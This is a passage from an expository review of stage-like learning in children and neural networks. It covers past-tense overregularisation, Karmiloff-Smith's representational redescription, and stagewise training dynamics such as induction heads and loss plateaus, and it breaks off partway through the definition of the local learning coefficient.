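Experiments also produce much higher rates. When Stanley Kuczaj, Abe's father, asked children to complete sentences, those aged 3 to 4 overregularised 29% of the time and those aged 5 to 6 49% of the time. Marcus and colleagues suspected that the task was partly responsible, because the experimenter says "swing" just before the child has to produce "swung". They found some support in Abe's conversations, where an adult had just used the plain form of the verb before 10.4% of his errors but before only 4.4% of his correct uses of the same verbs.

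With errors this rare, the early period without any might be an accident of small samples. If a child's error rate is always p, then the chance of n correct forms in a row is

(1 − p)ⁿ

Adam produced 424 correct irregular forms before his first error. If his error rate had been constant at its overall level of 1.8%, the chance of such a run would have been less than one in a thousand. The result for Sarah was similar. Eve produced only eight correct forms before her first error, which would happen about half the time without any change in her speech. So at least two children did get worse, though never by much.

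### A network with no rule in it

Until the mid-1980s, almost everyone assumed that only a rule could explain these errors. In 1986, Rumelhart and McClelland's *On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs* described a neural network that produced a similar dip in accuracy without a rule or a separate store of exceptions.

The network takes in the sound of a verb's plain form and puts out the sound of a past tense. Each of its 460 input units stands for a combination of properties of three neighbouring sounds. For example, one unit turns on when a word has a vowel between two consonants that block the flow of air through the mouth, as k and m do in "came". The 460 output units represent the past tense in the same way, and no unit stands for a word or for the ending -ed. Every input unit has an adjustable connection to every output unit, and all 211,600 connections start at zero.

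Each output unit adds up the connections from the input units that are on, and turns on with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−(total − threshold)/T))

T controls how random the response is. With a threshold of 0 and T set to 15, a total input of 45 turns the unit on about 95% of the time. During training, the program compares each output unit with the correct past tense. If a unit is off when it should be on, the program raises its connection from each active input unit by 1 and lowers its threshold by 1. If the unit is on when it should be off, the program does the reverse.

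Rumelhart and McClelland used a small network to show how this procedure produces a dip. It had eight input units and eight output units, and 18 pairs of patterns to learn. In 17 of the pairs, if unit 7 was on in the input, unit 8 was on in the output, and vice versa. In the one exception, unit 7 was on in both. They first trained the network on the exception and one regular pair, 20 times each, and it got nearly 90% of the output units right. They then trained it on all 18 pairs. Now the two units were swapped in 17 of every 18 examples, and after ten rounds the network swapped them for the exception too. After 40 rounds it was still wrong on the exception more often than right. The corrections for the exception began to dominate only when the network made few errors on the regular pairs, and after 500 rounds it got nearly everything right.

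The training list for real verbs had the same two phases.

| Phase | Verbs in the list | Regular verbs | Times through the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The 10 most frequent | 2 (20%) | 10 |
| 2 | Those 10 and the next 410 | 336 (80%) | 190 |

By the end of the first phase, the network did well on all ten verbs. When the second phase began, its performance on the eight irregular verbs dropped. For about 20 rounds its output matched forms such as "gived" better than "gave", and then its performance on the irregular verbs slowly recovered.

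Other details of the network's output also resembled children's speech. Kuczaj had found that errors like "wented" become more common relative to "goed" as children get older, and the network's output shifted in the same direction. Given 72 regular verbs that were not in its training list, the network produced a clear response to 66, and for 60 of these the correct past tense was among its clear responses. For "weep" it produced both "weeped" and "wept". Some of its other errors were odd, such as "typeded" for "type" and "squawked" as one of its responses for "squat".

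Rumelhart and McClelland warned that describing children's progress as three stages was "somewhat misleading", because the change is gradual and a child may use "came", "comed" and "camed" in the same conversation. They claimed that one mechanism, changing a little at a time, could produce a sequence that looks like memorising, then following a rule, then combining the two.

### Where the dip came from

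The network's performance began to fall exactly when Rumelhart and McClelland changed the training list, raising the share of regular verbs from 20% to 80%. In *On Language and Connectionism* (1988), Pinker and Prince made this their main objection to the network as a theory of child development. The errors were brought on by the new list rather than by anything inside the network. A different change could have produced a different curve, including one in which the network overregularised first and learned the exceptions later.

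Rumelhart and McClelland had reasons for the jump. The most common English verbs are mostly irregular, so a child who learns common verbs first will meet proportionally more regular verbs over time. They also assumed that children learn past tenses only for verbs they already know in the present tense, and that vocabulary grows explosively at some point. They admitted that their list made this growth more abrupt than it is in children.

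Pinker and Prince checked the assumption against speech samples from Adam, Eve and Sarah at five points in development. About half of each child's verbs were regular both before and after overregularisation began. Children's vocabulary spurt comes at about 18 months, more than a year too early to explain the errors. The network's explanation fits plurals even less well. Only four of the 25 most frequent countable nouns in English have irregular plurals, so irregular nouns never dominate a child's vocabulary. Yet Adam said "feet" nine times, and Sarah 18 times, before first saying "foots".

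The estimate of 50% had a weakness because many regular verbs are rare, and a short sample of speech will miss them. Marcus and colleagues therefore tried several other measures. About a quarter of the verb uses in the speech of adults around the three children were regular, and this proportion hardly changed. The children's total stock of regular verbs necessarily grew, but it grew faster before the errors began than while they were occurring. If an influx of regular verbs caused the errors, the fastest growth should have come with them or just before them. All the measures are evidence against a sudden influx, though they cover only three children, and nobody can observe which verbs a child is learning from.

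The network could also have failed because it was too simple. In *U-shaped learning and frequency effects in a multi-layered perceptron* (1991), Kim Plunkett and Virginia Marchman added a layer of units between input and output. They trained their networks on artificial verbs with four kinds of past tense at once: arbitrary changes like go/went, no change, vowel changes and added endings. These compete for the same connections, so progress on one can cause errors on another even if the list of verbs stays the same.

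Two years later, Plunkett and Marchman's *From rote learning to system building* replaced the sudden jump in vocabulary with a training list that grew gradually. The network still moved from learning verbs one by one to treating them systematically, and it made errors on irregular verbs. The timing of this shift depended on how many regular and irregular verbs the list contained by then. A steady increase in vocabulary could therefore reorganise the network without a new mechanism or a sudden change in its training.

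This answers the objection that a network needs a sudden change in its training list, but it does not show that children's errors arise in the same way. Marcus and colleagues had already criticised earlier simulations by Plunkett and Marchman. In one, performance started far below perfect and rose with small dips. In another, the network never got worse on verbs it had learned early and made errors only on newer ones. Adam, by contrast, had previously used correctly 15 of the 23 verbs he overregularised.

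### Memory that blocks a rule

Steven Pinker and his colleagues explain the same errors with two mechanisms. Memory stores irregular forms, and a rule can add -ed to any verb. Finding "went" in memory blocks the rule, but when the search fails, the rule supplies "goed". Marcus (1996) points out in *Why do children say "breaked"?* that adults do this too, and that many say "strived" because they have rarely heard "strove". Children have heard every irregular form fewer times than adults have, so their searches fail more often.

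This words-and-rules account explains the low error rate and the slow recovery. Children don't need correction to stop saying "goed". Each time a parent says "went", the child's memory of the word gets stronger, and the rule applies less often. Marcus and colleagues found that children made fewer errors on verbs whose past tense their parents used more often. By their figures, first-graders overregularise 2.8% of the time and fourth-graders about 0.8%. Even adults make these errors, though perhaps only a few times in 100,000 irregular past tenses.

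Children made fewer errors on an irregular verb if it sounded like other irregular verbs that change in the same way, as "sing" sounds like "ring". That fits both accounts, since a memory may well link similar words. But children did not make more errors on irregular verbs that sounded like many regular ones, which helped to separate the accounts. A network should make more errors on these verbs because similar words share input units and therefore connections.

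Made-up verbs allow a cleaner comparison because nobody can have memorised their past tenses. Prasada and Pinker (1993), in *Generalisation of Regular and Irregular Morphological Patterns*, used some that sounded like real verbs and some that did not.

| Made-up verb | Words-and-rules prediction | Single-network prediction | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|
| spling → splung | Likely, because it resembles "sing" and "cling" | Likely, for the same reason | Accepted it readily |
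| nist → nust | Unlikely | Unlikely | Did not accept it readily |
| plip → plipped | Easy | Easy, because it resembles many regular verbs | Produced it reliably |
| ploamph → ploamphed | As easy as "plipped" | Harder, because it resembles few verbs | Produced it reliably |

The 1986 network's tendency to add the regular ending varied strongly with how familiar a verb sounded, while people's did not. This is the best evidence for a rule in the dispute, because a rule can apply to any verb, however it sounds. The evidence is clearer against that network than against networks in general, since one with a different design or a larger vocabulary might be less sensitive to sound.

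McClelland and Patterson, in *Rules or Connections in Past-Tense Inflections*, compared the two sides' other predictions. If Pinker is right, children should acquire the regular ending suddenly, it should apply uniformly whatever a verb sounds like or means, and brain damage should be able to impair the rule while sparing memory, or the reverse. If a single network handles all verbs, children should learn the ending gradually, and its use should vary by degrees with a verb's sound and meaning. McClelland and Patterson argued that the evidence favoured the single-network predictions. Looking back after 25 years, Seidenberg and Plaut (2012) wrote that it was not clear who had won, though they thought the debate had drawn researchers' attention to the statistics of the language children hear.

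### Newer networks and made-up words

Larger networks removed some of the early failures. In 2018, Kirov and Cotterell returned to the past tense with a network that reads and writes a word one symbol at a time. According to *How do we get there?* (2022), it was nearly perfect on regular verbs it had not seen and correct on 28.6% of unseen irregular ones. The low score on irregular verbs is not much of a failure, since a person who has never heard the past tense of an irregular verb can only guess it.

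A better test is whether a network treats made-up verbs as people do. Corkery and colleagues ran this test in 2019 and found only weak to moderate agreement. *Transformers over-extend what humans underlearn* (2025) gives the correlations with human judgments as 0.15 to 0.56 for regular forms and 0.23 to 0.41 for irregular ones. High accuracy on real verbs was therefore weak evidence that the network generalised as people do.

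*Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century* (2023) notes that early networks differed from children in how they overused both regular and irregular patterns. For example, with irregular patterns, preschoolers very rarely say "brang" for "brought", whereas the 1986 network turned "slip" into "slept".

Recent studies of transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, have covered languages other than English. Some Spanish verbs use one stem in the first person singular of the present tense and throughout the present subjunctive, as in "pongo" (I put), "ponga" and "pongas". Neither sound nor meaning explains why these forms share a stem. *Transformers over-extend what humans underlearn* compared transformers with people on made-up verbs of this kind and found that the transformers extended the pattern more readily than the people did.

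*Character-aware Transformers Learn an Irregular Morphological Pattern Yet None Generalize Like Humans* (2026) compared transformers' answers with those that 107 native Spanish speakers had given on the same task. The task was to supply a third form of each of 15 made-up verbs after seeing two. The verbs' stems alternated in unfamiliar ways, such as between "bus-" and "but-". The transformers learned the irregular pattern found in real Spanish verbs, but none generalised it as the speakers did.

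These comparisons show that the networks differ from people, but they don't settle whether the networks use rules or analogy. *Derivational Morphology Reveals Analogical Generalization in Large Language Models* (2024) argues that the models use analogy when they form new words from old ones, as "kindness" comes from "kind". *Community size rather than grammatical complexity better predicts Large Language Model accuracy* (2025) tested models on 30 made-up words in each of Catalan, English, Greek and Spanish. The number of speakers a language has predicted accuracy better than the complexity of its grammar. This is probably because languages with more speakers have more text to learn from, which matters whether the models use rules or analogy.

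Intervening on the network itself may be more informative, and Rumelhart and McClelland's critics could not do this with children. *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?* (2026) examines the choice between "a" and "an", which depends on the first sound of the next word. A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers. The researchers found that one direction in these numbers corresponds to the relevant feature of the sound. They then created artificial tokens that differ only along that direction. If the model's choice of article follows the change, it must be using the sound, since it cannot have memorised an article for a token that does not exist. Using a sound feature productively is part of what people mean by a rule, but a network could also use it in a graded way that fits analogy better.

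Even a network that matched human behaviour perfectly would be compatible with both theories. *Not-So-Strange Love* (McCoy, 2026) describes a network that McCoy and colleagues trained on many artificial languages based on a formal theory of how syllables are built. The network could then learn a new syllable pattern from 100 examples, while a standard network needed 20,000. It could also learn languages that are impossible under the theory, but these took far more training. The system follows a theory of discrete rules at one level and consists of graded connections at another, so a network's success does not show that rules are absent.

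### Whether the dip is a change of system

The dip also depends on what researchers count as an error. Young children often leave a verb in its plain form, as in "yesterday I go". Marcus and colleagues left these forms out of their error rate because they wanted to know which past tense a child chooses, and a child who says "go" has not chosen one.

| | "Went" | "Go" | "Goed" | Overregularisation rate | All errors |
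|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier month | 80 | 20 | 0 | 0% | 20% |
| Later month | 90 | 2 | 8 | 8% | 10% |

The child says "went" more often in the later month and makes half as many errors, but the overregularisation rate has risen. Something like this may well happen in real development, because Marcus and colleagues found that overregularisation begins when children stop leaving past tenses unmarked. The timing of that change predicted the first errors better than any measure of vocabulary did. A child who could not recall "went" used to say "go" and now says "goed". The child may now be treating the past tense as compulsory, with memory for "went" improving all along.

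Average accuracy can also fall without the child getting worse at any verb. If a child who has mastered ten irregular verbs adds ten more and gets half of the new ones wrong, average accuracy falls from 100% to 75%. This cannot fully explain Adam's errors, because he got 15 verbs wrong that he had once used correctly. For many other children, researchers have only averages, so they cannot tell whether the child got worse at particular verbs.

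A U-shaped curve could therefore come from a new rule, from a change in the examples a single mechanism learns from, or from a child starting to mark tense every time. Other skills, such as balancing blocks on a narrow support, follow a similar curve, and there too the shape alone does not identify the cause.

The past tense plausibly meets one criterion for a stage, a difference in kind, because memorising alone cannot explain why a child says "ricked". Concurrence looks weak, even between two endings as similar as the plural and the past tense. If children acquired a general ability to form rules, they should start overregularising both at about the same time. Adam first overregularised a verb at 2 years 11 months but first said "foots" at 3 years 9 months. For Sarah the gap was about two years. However, "foot" is only one noun, and either child may have made mistakes with other plurals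 sooner.

Abruptness is even harder to judge. Marcus and colleagues wanted daily recordings of several children over several years, but none existed. Adam's transcripts come from two or three sessions a month. At an error rate of 2%, a child makes about one error in every 50 irregular past tenses, so even a rule learned overnight might not show up in such records for weeks.

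## Representational redescription as recurring phases within each domain

Children learning to balance blocks on a narrow bar can also go from right to wrong and back again, much as they go from "went" to "goed" and back to "went". Annette Karmiloff-Smith, a psychologist who trained in Piaget's laboratory in Geneva, thought both patterns had the same explanation. She proposed that children keep working on a skill they already perform well, and that the mind recodes the knowledge behind it into more explicit and flexible forms, a process she called representational redescription.

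Karmiloff-Smith divided the process into phases, which differ from Piaget's stages. *Representational redescription and the development of cognitive flexibility* (Spensley, 1995) explains that a stage describes a child's thinking as a whole and corresponds to an age range, whereas a phase applies to a single task or subject. Children pass through the phases in the same order each time, but a seven-year-old might be in the third phase for using "a" and "the" and in the first for playing a tune on the piano. *Précis of Beyond modularity* (Karmiloff-Smith, 1994) states that development rarely involves stagelike change across domains.

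### Three phases and four levels

In the first phase, children learn from the world around them, keeping whatever works, until they succeed reliably. Karmiloff-Smith called this reliable success behavioural mastery. Children still store each success separately. In the second phase, they look for what these stored successes have in common. They now pay less attention to what happens in front of them, so they may make new mistakes. In the third phase, they reconcile their own ideas with the evidence.

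Spensley gives an example from French, in which "un mouchoir" can mean either "a handkerchief" or "one handkerchief". Young children use "un" correctly for both meanings. Later, some say "un de mouchoir" when they mean exactly one. This is wrong, but it suggests they have noticed that "un" has two meanings. Later still, they go back to using "un" for both.

Karmiloff-Smith also distinguished four levels at which the mind can hold the same knowledge. The examples in the last column are illustrations.

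| Level | What the child can do with the knowledge | How it might look in block balancing |
|---|---|---|
| Implicit | Use it, but only as part of the original skill | Balances a block by feel |
| Explicit, but not conscious | Connect it with other knowledge | Treats all blocks alike without being aware of it |
| Conscious | Think about it | Pictures where a block will balance |
| Open to verbal report | Put it into words | Says that one end is heavier |

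A child keeps the earlier levels after reaching a new one, and may never reach the last. Some of the evidence for separate levels comes from Karmiloff-Smith's study of how French-speaking children use articles and possessives. Thomas and Johnson (2018), in *Karmiloff-Smith from Piaget to neuroconstructivism*, report that children began to choose the right word between the ages of 4 and 5. Later they began to correct themselves, and later still they could explain their choice. One child, aged 8 years 4 months, explained having said "the book" because there was only one book among the objects. In this study, the children's knowledge seems to have become more explicit without any drop in performance.

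### Blocks that will not balance in the middle

In *If you want to get ahead, get a theory*, Karmiloff-Smith and Inhelder (1974) asked 44 children in Geneva, aged 4½ to 9½, to balance blocks across a metal rod one centimetre wide. Some blocks had their weight spread evenly, some were visibly heavier at one end, and some looked even but had metal hidden inside. They saw 23 of the children again about a year later.

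According to Thomas and Johnson, four- and five-year-olds could eventually balance the blocks by feel, moving each one over the rod and catching it until it stayed up. Six- and seven-year-olds did worse because they believed things balance in the middle. They kept placing uneven blocks at the geometric centre, and Spensley adds that they ended up calling these blocks impossible to balance. When they had to keep their eyes shut, they went back to balancing by feel and succeeded, so they had not lost the earlier skill. Eight- and nine-year-olds succeeded with their eyes open. They often tried the centre first but moved the block if it tipped, and some considered whether one end might be heavier.

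Karmiloff-Smith and Inhelder argued that the same result can mean different things to different children. If an uneven block balances off-centre, a child who only wants it to stay up has succeeded, while one who believes that everything balances in the middle has seen a counterexample.

The three age groups come partly from later retellings. The 1974 paper described seven kinds of action sequence, and Spensley points out that it gave no figures for how many children used each. Karmiloff-Smith and Inhelder warned that the ages were rough and that the processes were not "stage-bound". They noted that children's verbal explanations fell into stages more neatly than their actions did. They also had 22 of the children build toy railway tracks, and found that a child who treated failure as evidence about a theory in one task might treat it simply as failure in the other.

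Spensley repeated part of the study with English children. The table gives the percentage of each age group who balanced each of four small blocks. The figures in the headings show how far the balance point was from the centre, as a percentage of the distance to the end.

| Age | Even (0%) | Slightly uneven, hidden (22%) | Visibly uneven (42%) | Very uneven, hidden (49%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100% | 100% | 60% | 20% |
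| 5 | 83% | 33% | 17% | 0% |
| 6 | 100% | 100% | 75% | 63% |
| 7 | 100% | 100% | 80% | 80% |
| 8 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Performance does dip at age 5, but the comparison is weak. Each group had only four to eight children, the four-year-olds used a bar more than twice as wide, and several five-year-olds gave up easily. The bigger problem for representational redescription is that the four-year-olds had not mastered the task. Only one of the five balanced all four small blocks, and all five already tended to start near the middle. Children may therefore not have to master a task before they form a theory about it.

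Karmiloff-Smith could reply that these children had already left the first phase. But the youngest, a boy of 4 years 3 months, had never done a task like this, so he had had little chance to master it and move on. The evidence for the later part of the sequence is stronger. *The Impact of a Construction Play on 5- to 6-Year-Old Children’s Reasoning* (Weber, Reuter and Leuchter, 2020) also describes children coming to believe that everything balances in the middle, and later learning that the distribution of weight matters.

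Children also put their knowledge into words earlier than the theory predicts. In the second phase they should not yet be able to state their theory, but the five-year-olds who insisted on the centre could explain their belief and added that the two sides must be equal. Spensley suspected that they had learned this from using balance scales at school. Karmiloff-Smith accepted that other people influence development, so she could treat these statements as taught rather than as redescribed knowledge, but then a correct explanation is poor evidence that a child has reached the highest level.

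### A man with two heads

Karmiloff-Smith used drawing to test whether early skills are as inflexible as the theory implies. In 1990, she asked children to draw a man, a house and an animal, and then versions of each that do not exist. Children aged 4 to 6 changed the size or shape of parts, or left parts out. Those aged 8 to 10 also moved parts around and borrowed from other categories, for example by drawing a creature half human and half animal.

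She concluded that the younger children had a fixed routine for drawing a man, which they had to run from beginning to end. To check that they were not merely less inventive, she asked eight five-year-olds to draw a man with two heads. Seven of them drew a second body as well. They had no trouble drawing a house with wings, perhaps because they could add the wings at the end.

Spensley tested the idea of a fixed routine more directly with 28 children aged 4 to 9. While a child was drawing a man, she knocked a jar of pens onto the floor and asked for help picking them up. The children then carried on where they had left off. When she asked for a man with a beard, all but two drew the beard along with the face instead of adding it at the end. Only three children kept the same order in every drawing for the parts they always included.

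She then asked 15 other children, aged 4 to 6, to draw specific kinds of strange men, such as one with too many of something or one with a body part in the wrong place. Fourteen drew all of them. Children also took about as long to copy a man with two heads (99.7 seconds on average) as a man with a hat and bow tie (98.9 seconds), so the second head was not especially hard to copy. Spensley and Taylor (1999) argued against a fixed routine in *The Development of Cognitive Flexibility*.

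Karmiloff-Smith accepted these points about drawing, but thought it was a special case because the marks on the paper show a child where to resume. She kept the idea that early skills run in a fixed sequence. Playing a tune on the piano would be a fairer test of that idea because it leaves no such marks.

A larger study partly supported her. Picard and Vinter (2007), in *Relationships Between Procedural Rigidity and Interrepresentational Change in Children’s Drawing Behavior*, asked 240 children aged 5 to 9 to draw objects such as a house with wings or a house that looked like a boot. When children drew from imagination, the older ones blended the two objects more fully and interrupted their usual drawing routine earlier. But children of all ages mostly kept to their usual order, so a fixed order did not prevent them from inventing something new.

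Children also became able to interrupt the routine before they could produce the most elaborate combinations. Karmiloff-Smith had expected the abilities to interrupt a routine and to combine two routines to appear together, as results of the same redescription. Picard and Vinter suggest that redescription includes several processes, one of which is control over starting and stopping an action.

### What does the redescribing?

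Karmiloff-Smith attributed redescription to "metaprocesses" that act on stored knowledge, but did not specify how they work. Spensley tried to work out what a programmer would need to know to build them, and found a problem in the first phase. Suppose a French child stores every use of "un" separately, including one for a particular dog in the park last Tuesday. None of these memories will exactly fit a new occasion, so the child can't use them to speak correctly. If the child instead groups the uses by whether "un" means "a" or "one", the child has already made the distinction that redescription is supposed to discover.

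Commentators on Karmiloff-Smith's 1992 book, *Beyond Modularity*, complained that its theory was underspecified. She replied that she had said so herself and had hoped they would suggest solutions. This is a fair answer for a research programme, but it leaves the theory without a testable mechanism. The theory also doesn't clearly explain why redescription sometimes never happens, as when adults speak their first language fluently but can't state most of its grammar.

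Karmiloff-Smith's claim about what starts redescription is easier to assess. Piaget thought conflict drives development, whereas she thought stable success allows a child to reflect. In Siegler and Jenkins's study, the children who discovered a faster way to add often did so on easy problems, which supports her claim. In Shrager and Siegler's simulation, practice frees attention that the program then uses to inspect its own procedure, which may be how success leads to reflection.

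Spensley proposed that surprise, as well as success, might prompt redescription. In Spensley's example, Stacey, a girl of 7 years 11 months, spent 3 minutes 40 seconds on her first uneven block, hardly moving it from the centre. Then she pushed it too far and it fell the other way. After that surprise, she kept adjusting it around the right point until it balanced, and she balanced every later block in under 18 seconds. One child's session cannot show whether surprise usually prompts redescription.

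### Can a neural network redescribe what it knows?

In 1993, Andy Clark and Karmiloff-Smith argued in *The Cognizer's Innards* that ordinary neural networks do not redescribe their own knowledge. Training can give a network a skill, but the knowledge stays embedded in the connection weights that produce the skill. McClelland's balance-scale network, for example, learned to rank the numbers of weights on the scale from one to five. A researcher can find this ranking in its connections, but the network can use it only to predict which side will go down. To redescribe the ranking, the network would have to recode it in a form it could also use for other problems. Dennett (1993), in *Learning and Labeling*, agreed that the field needed a model of a mind that "enriches itself from within by re-representing the knowledge that it has already represented".

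Thomas and Johnson report that Karmiloff-Smith had doubted whether networks could model anything beyond implicit learning, but became more enthusiastic about them after working with network researchers in San Diego. She also gave up the detailed model of phases and levels that she had published in 1986. In 2018, Thomas and Johnson still thought that flexibility was beyond artificial networks, which could master image recognition or chess but could not make connections between domains.

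That is no longer true, since a single language model can now write a program, translate a poem and explain an error in a proof. But this flexibility does not prove that a network has redescribed anything. Language models learn from text about all these subjects, so they may acquire general forms of knowledge directly. That text also includes people's explanations of how to do things, so a model that explains how to add may be drawing on those explanations rather than on access to its own method, much as Spensley's five-year-olds may have repeated what they had learned about balance at school.

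The study of how a language model chooses between "a" and "an" offers better evidence, because the researchers could isolate the sound feature the model uses and apply it to artificial tokens. The model's representation is therefore less tied to particular words than the 1993 argument might suggest. But training may have produced this general form from the start, so the study does not show that the model first learned to choose correctly and then recoded what it had learned.

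Checkpoints from training could help settle this. Researchers could find the checkpoint after which the model stops getting better at choosing between "a" and "an", then test whether the sound feature becomes usable at later checkpoints in another task, such as judging rhymes. They would still have to rule out that the further training had taught the model the new task directly.

### Small staircases or waves?

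Karmiloff-Smith's phases best meet the criterion of qualitative difference. A four-year-old who balances a block by feel and an eight-year-old who allows for a heavy end both succeed, but by different methods, and a six-year-old's errors are evidence of a third. Whether the phases follow a fixed order is less certain. Part of the order is true by definition, because a child cannot recode a skill before having it. The claim that children master a skill before forming a theory about it could be false, and Spensley's four-year-olds are evidence against it.

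The theory does not require abrupt change, and Spensley found many children who could balance some uneven blocks but not others. It also does not require different domains to change at the same time, though knowledge within one domain should become flexible in related ways at about the same time. Picard and Vinter's results are evidence against this within-domain prediction for drawing, and they also weaken the case for a single organising structure. Nobody has measured redescription independently of the flexible behaviour it is meant to explain.

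Children therefore go through the phases separately in each domain, and they keep their earlier representations as they form later ones. A six-year-old who insists that blocks balance at their centre, but balances them by feel with closed eyes, has two methods available, as Siegler's model would predict. The two theories differ more on whether the child is open to new evidence. Vinter and Marot (2007), in *The development of context sensitivity in children's graphic copying strategies*, point out that in Siegler's model a change of context should be able to change which strategy a child chooses, whereas Karmiloff-Smith's model implies that children are closed to outside influence at certain periods.

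Evidence is mixed on whether children who insist on balancing blocks at the centre change their approach after seeing one balanced off-centre. Some of Karmiloff-Smith's children kept trying the centre even with an identical block balanced off-centre in front of them. But Joshua, a six-year-old in Spensley's study who had also insisted on the centre, balanced two uneven blocks himself after watching her balance one. He still refused to move the most uneven block far enough.

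## How neural network training is divided into stages

McClelland's balance-scale network went through long plateaus and quick changes, although training altered its weights only slightly at each step. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, derived an equation for the timing of such changes in deep linear networks, a simpler kind in which every layer only multiplies its inputs by weights and adds up the results.

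### Steps that follow from an equation

The network learns which properties belong to which items. Its input identifies an item, such as a canary, a salmon, an oak or a rose, and its output gives the item's properties, such as whether it can move or fly and whether it has bark or petals. Some items share properties. For example, canaries and salmon can both move, but oaks and roses can't. A standard technique, singular value decomposition, breaks the table of items and properties into separate patterns like this one and gives each a strength, s, which measures how much of the table the pattern accounts for. The pattern that separates animals from plants is stronger than the one that separates birds from fish.

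Let a be the strength with which the network reproduces a pattern. It starts close to 0 and ends at s. The network has two layers of weights, and a is the product of the pattern's strength in the first layer, p, and in the second, q. Training changes each layer at a rate that depends on the other:

τ dp/dt = q(s − a) and τ dq/dt = p(s − a)

If the two layers start out equally weak, these combine into one equation:

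τ da/dt = 2a(s − a)

Time, t, counts passes through the training examples, and τ is a constant that is larger when the training steps are smaller. Progress is slow at first because a is small, and slow at the end because little remains to be learned. The result is an S-shaped curve:

a(t) = s e^(2st/τ) / (e^(2st/τ) − 1 + s/a₀)

where a₀ is the starting value. The curve reaches half its final height at

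t = (τ/2s) × ln(s/a₀ − 1)

With a starting value of 0.001, patterns of three different strengths develop as follows.

| Strength of pattern | 10% learned | Half learned | 90% learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.76τ | 1.04τ | 1.31τ |
| 3.5 | 0.85τ | 1.17τ | 1.48τ |
| 1 | 2.35τ | 3.45τ | 4.55τ |

If the data contain patterns with strengths 4 and 1, the network almost finishes learning the first before it makes much progress on the second. Little learning happens for about 1τ in between, and a graph of the error shows two steps. If the strengths are 4 and 3.5, the network learns the two patterns nearly together and the steps merge. The same law produces both results, depending only on how far apart the strengths are. This overlap differs somewhat from the one Siegler described, because the network keeps the patterns it has learned, while children's strategies also fade.

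How abrupt a step looks depends on the starting weights. If a₀ is a thousand times smaller, the pattern of strength 4 reaches its halfway point at 1.90τ instead of 1.04τ, but the rise from 10% to 90% still takes 0.55τ. A researcher can make the wait as long as they like compared with the rise by choosing a small enough starting value.

A linear network with one layer of weights can compute everything that the two-layer network can, but it doesn't learn in steps. Each pattern improves fastest at the start and is half learned after about 0.69τ, whatever its strength.

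The two-layer network also makes temporary mistakes. Partway through training, its prediction that a salmon can fly rises, because it has learned what salmon and canaries share but not yet what separates birds from fish. The prediction later falls. Unlike the 1986 past-tense network, this one makes such mistakes without any change to its training data.

The effect of a training example can also change as the network learns. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, trained a two-layer linear network on a similar hierarchy of living things and measured how leaving out one item affected the others. The dog example helped the network with sparrows while it was learning to separate animals from plants, but made it worse at sparrows once it was learning to separate mammals from birds.

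Saxe and colleagues' solution assumes small starting weights, small training steps and nearly uncorrelated inputs. It does not apply to a network that has already learned a lot before training begins. Language models are also not linear, so researchers have to take measurements to look for their stages.

### Transformers and induction heads

Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, represent each token as a list of numbers, which their layers update in turn. The layers contain attention heads, which move information between tokens. At each token, a head divides its attention among that token and the earlier ones, then adds information from each to the current token's list in proportion to the attention it gets.

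In-context learning means using examples in the current input to answer, without changing the weights. For example, a model that has just read three English words with their French translations may translate a fourth. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, measured it more broadly, by how much lower the loss is at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th. A model that makes good use of earlier text should predict later tokens better.

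They proposed that much of this ability comes from induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. Suppose that a text contains the name "Dursley", which a model may read as the tokens "D", "urs" and "ley". When the text later reaches "D" and "urs" again, two heads work together to complete the name:

1. A head in an earlier layer has already added to each token some information about the token before it. The first "ley" therefore carries the information that it came after "urs".
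2. At the second "urs", the induction head, in a later layer, looks for a token that came after "urs". It finds "ley" and makes "ley" a more likely prediction.

The method works for any pair of tokens, even in a random sequence, so the name does not need to have appeared in the training data. An ordinary transformer needs at least two layers to do this, because the second head uses information that the first head adds.

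In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) analysed how induction heads form in a very simple two-layer transformer. The network receives a series of items, each followed by a label, then receives one of the items again and has to output its label. Muşat and colleagues proved that, under simplifying assumptions, three parts of the mechanism always develop in the same order, starting with the part nearest the output and working backwards.

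The network first learns to output whatever its second layer retrieves, which at this point is only an average of everything in the input, including the right label. Next, the second layer learns which label to attend to. This is slow because the untrained first layer provides only a faint signal about which item goes with which label. Once the second layer works, the first layer improves quickly. For long inputs, the total training time grows with the square of the number of item-label pairs.

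### Drops and plateaus in the loss

Developmental interpretability is the study of how abilities and mechanisms form during training. In *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models*, Kendiukhov (2025) compares it to embryology. The simplest way to look for stages is to plot the loss and see where its trend changes.

A language model's training loss mostly falls smoothly and at a slowing rate. Olsson and colleagues examined 34 transformers and found one exception to this pattern, a short period early on when the loss fell more steeply again. It came between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, which for large models is 1% or 2% of the way through training.

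During this period, the 500th token's advantage in loss over the 50th rose from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 and then stayed there. A difference of 0.4 means the probability of the correct token is typically about 1.5 times as high. Induction heads formed in the same period. Ordinary one-layer models had no such drop, never formed induction heads and gained little in-context learning.

Some predictions got worse while the average improved. In the opening paragraph of a Harry Potter book, the models became much better at completing later mentions of "Dursleys". But they became worse at predicting "Potter" after "Mrs", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

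A change is visible in the average loss only if it affects a great many tokens. Olsson and colleagues note that learning arithmetic, for example, would barely change the loss. A smooth curve is therefore weak evidence that nothing important has changed. The cause of a visible drop is also uncertain, because something else may have developed in the same period and made both induction heads and other kinds of in-context learning possible. Olsson and colleagues had only about 15 checkpoints for the large models, so changes that happened at different times could look simultaneous.

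### Plateaus in the local learning coefficient

In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) looked for stages in the local learning coefficient (LLC) rather than in the loss. The LLC is lower when there are more ways to change the weights slightly without raising the loss.

To define it, take a network whose weights are at a local minimum of the loss, and consider all nearby settings of the weights whose loss is higher by no more than a small amount ε. Let V(ε) be the volume these settings occupy. As ε shrinks, the volume shrinks too, roughly as

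V(ε) ≈ c × ε^λ

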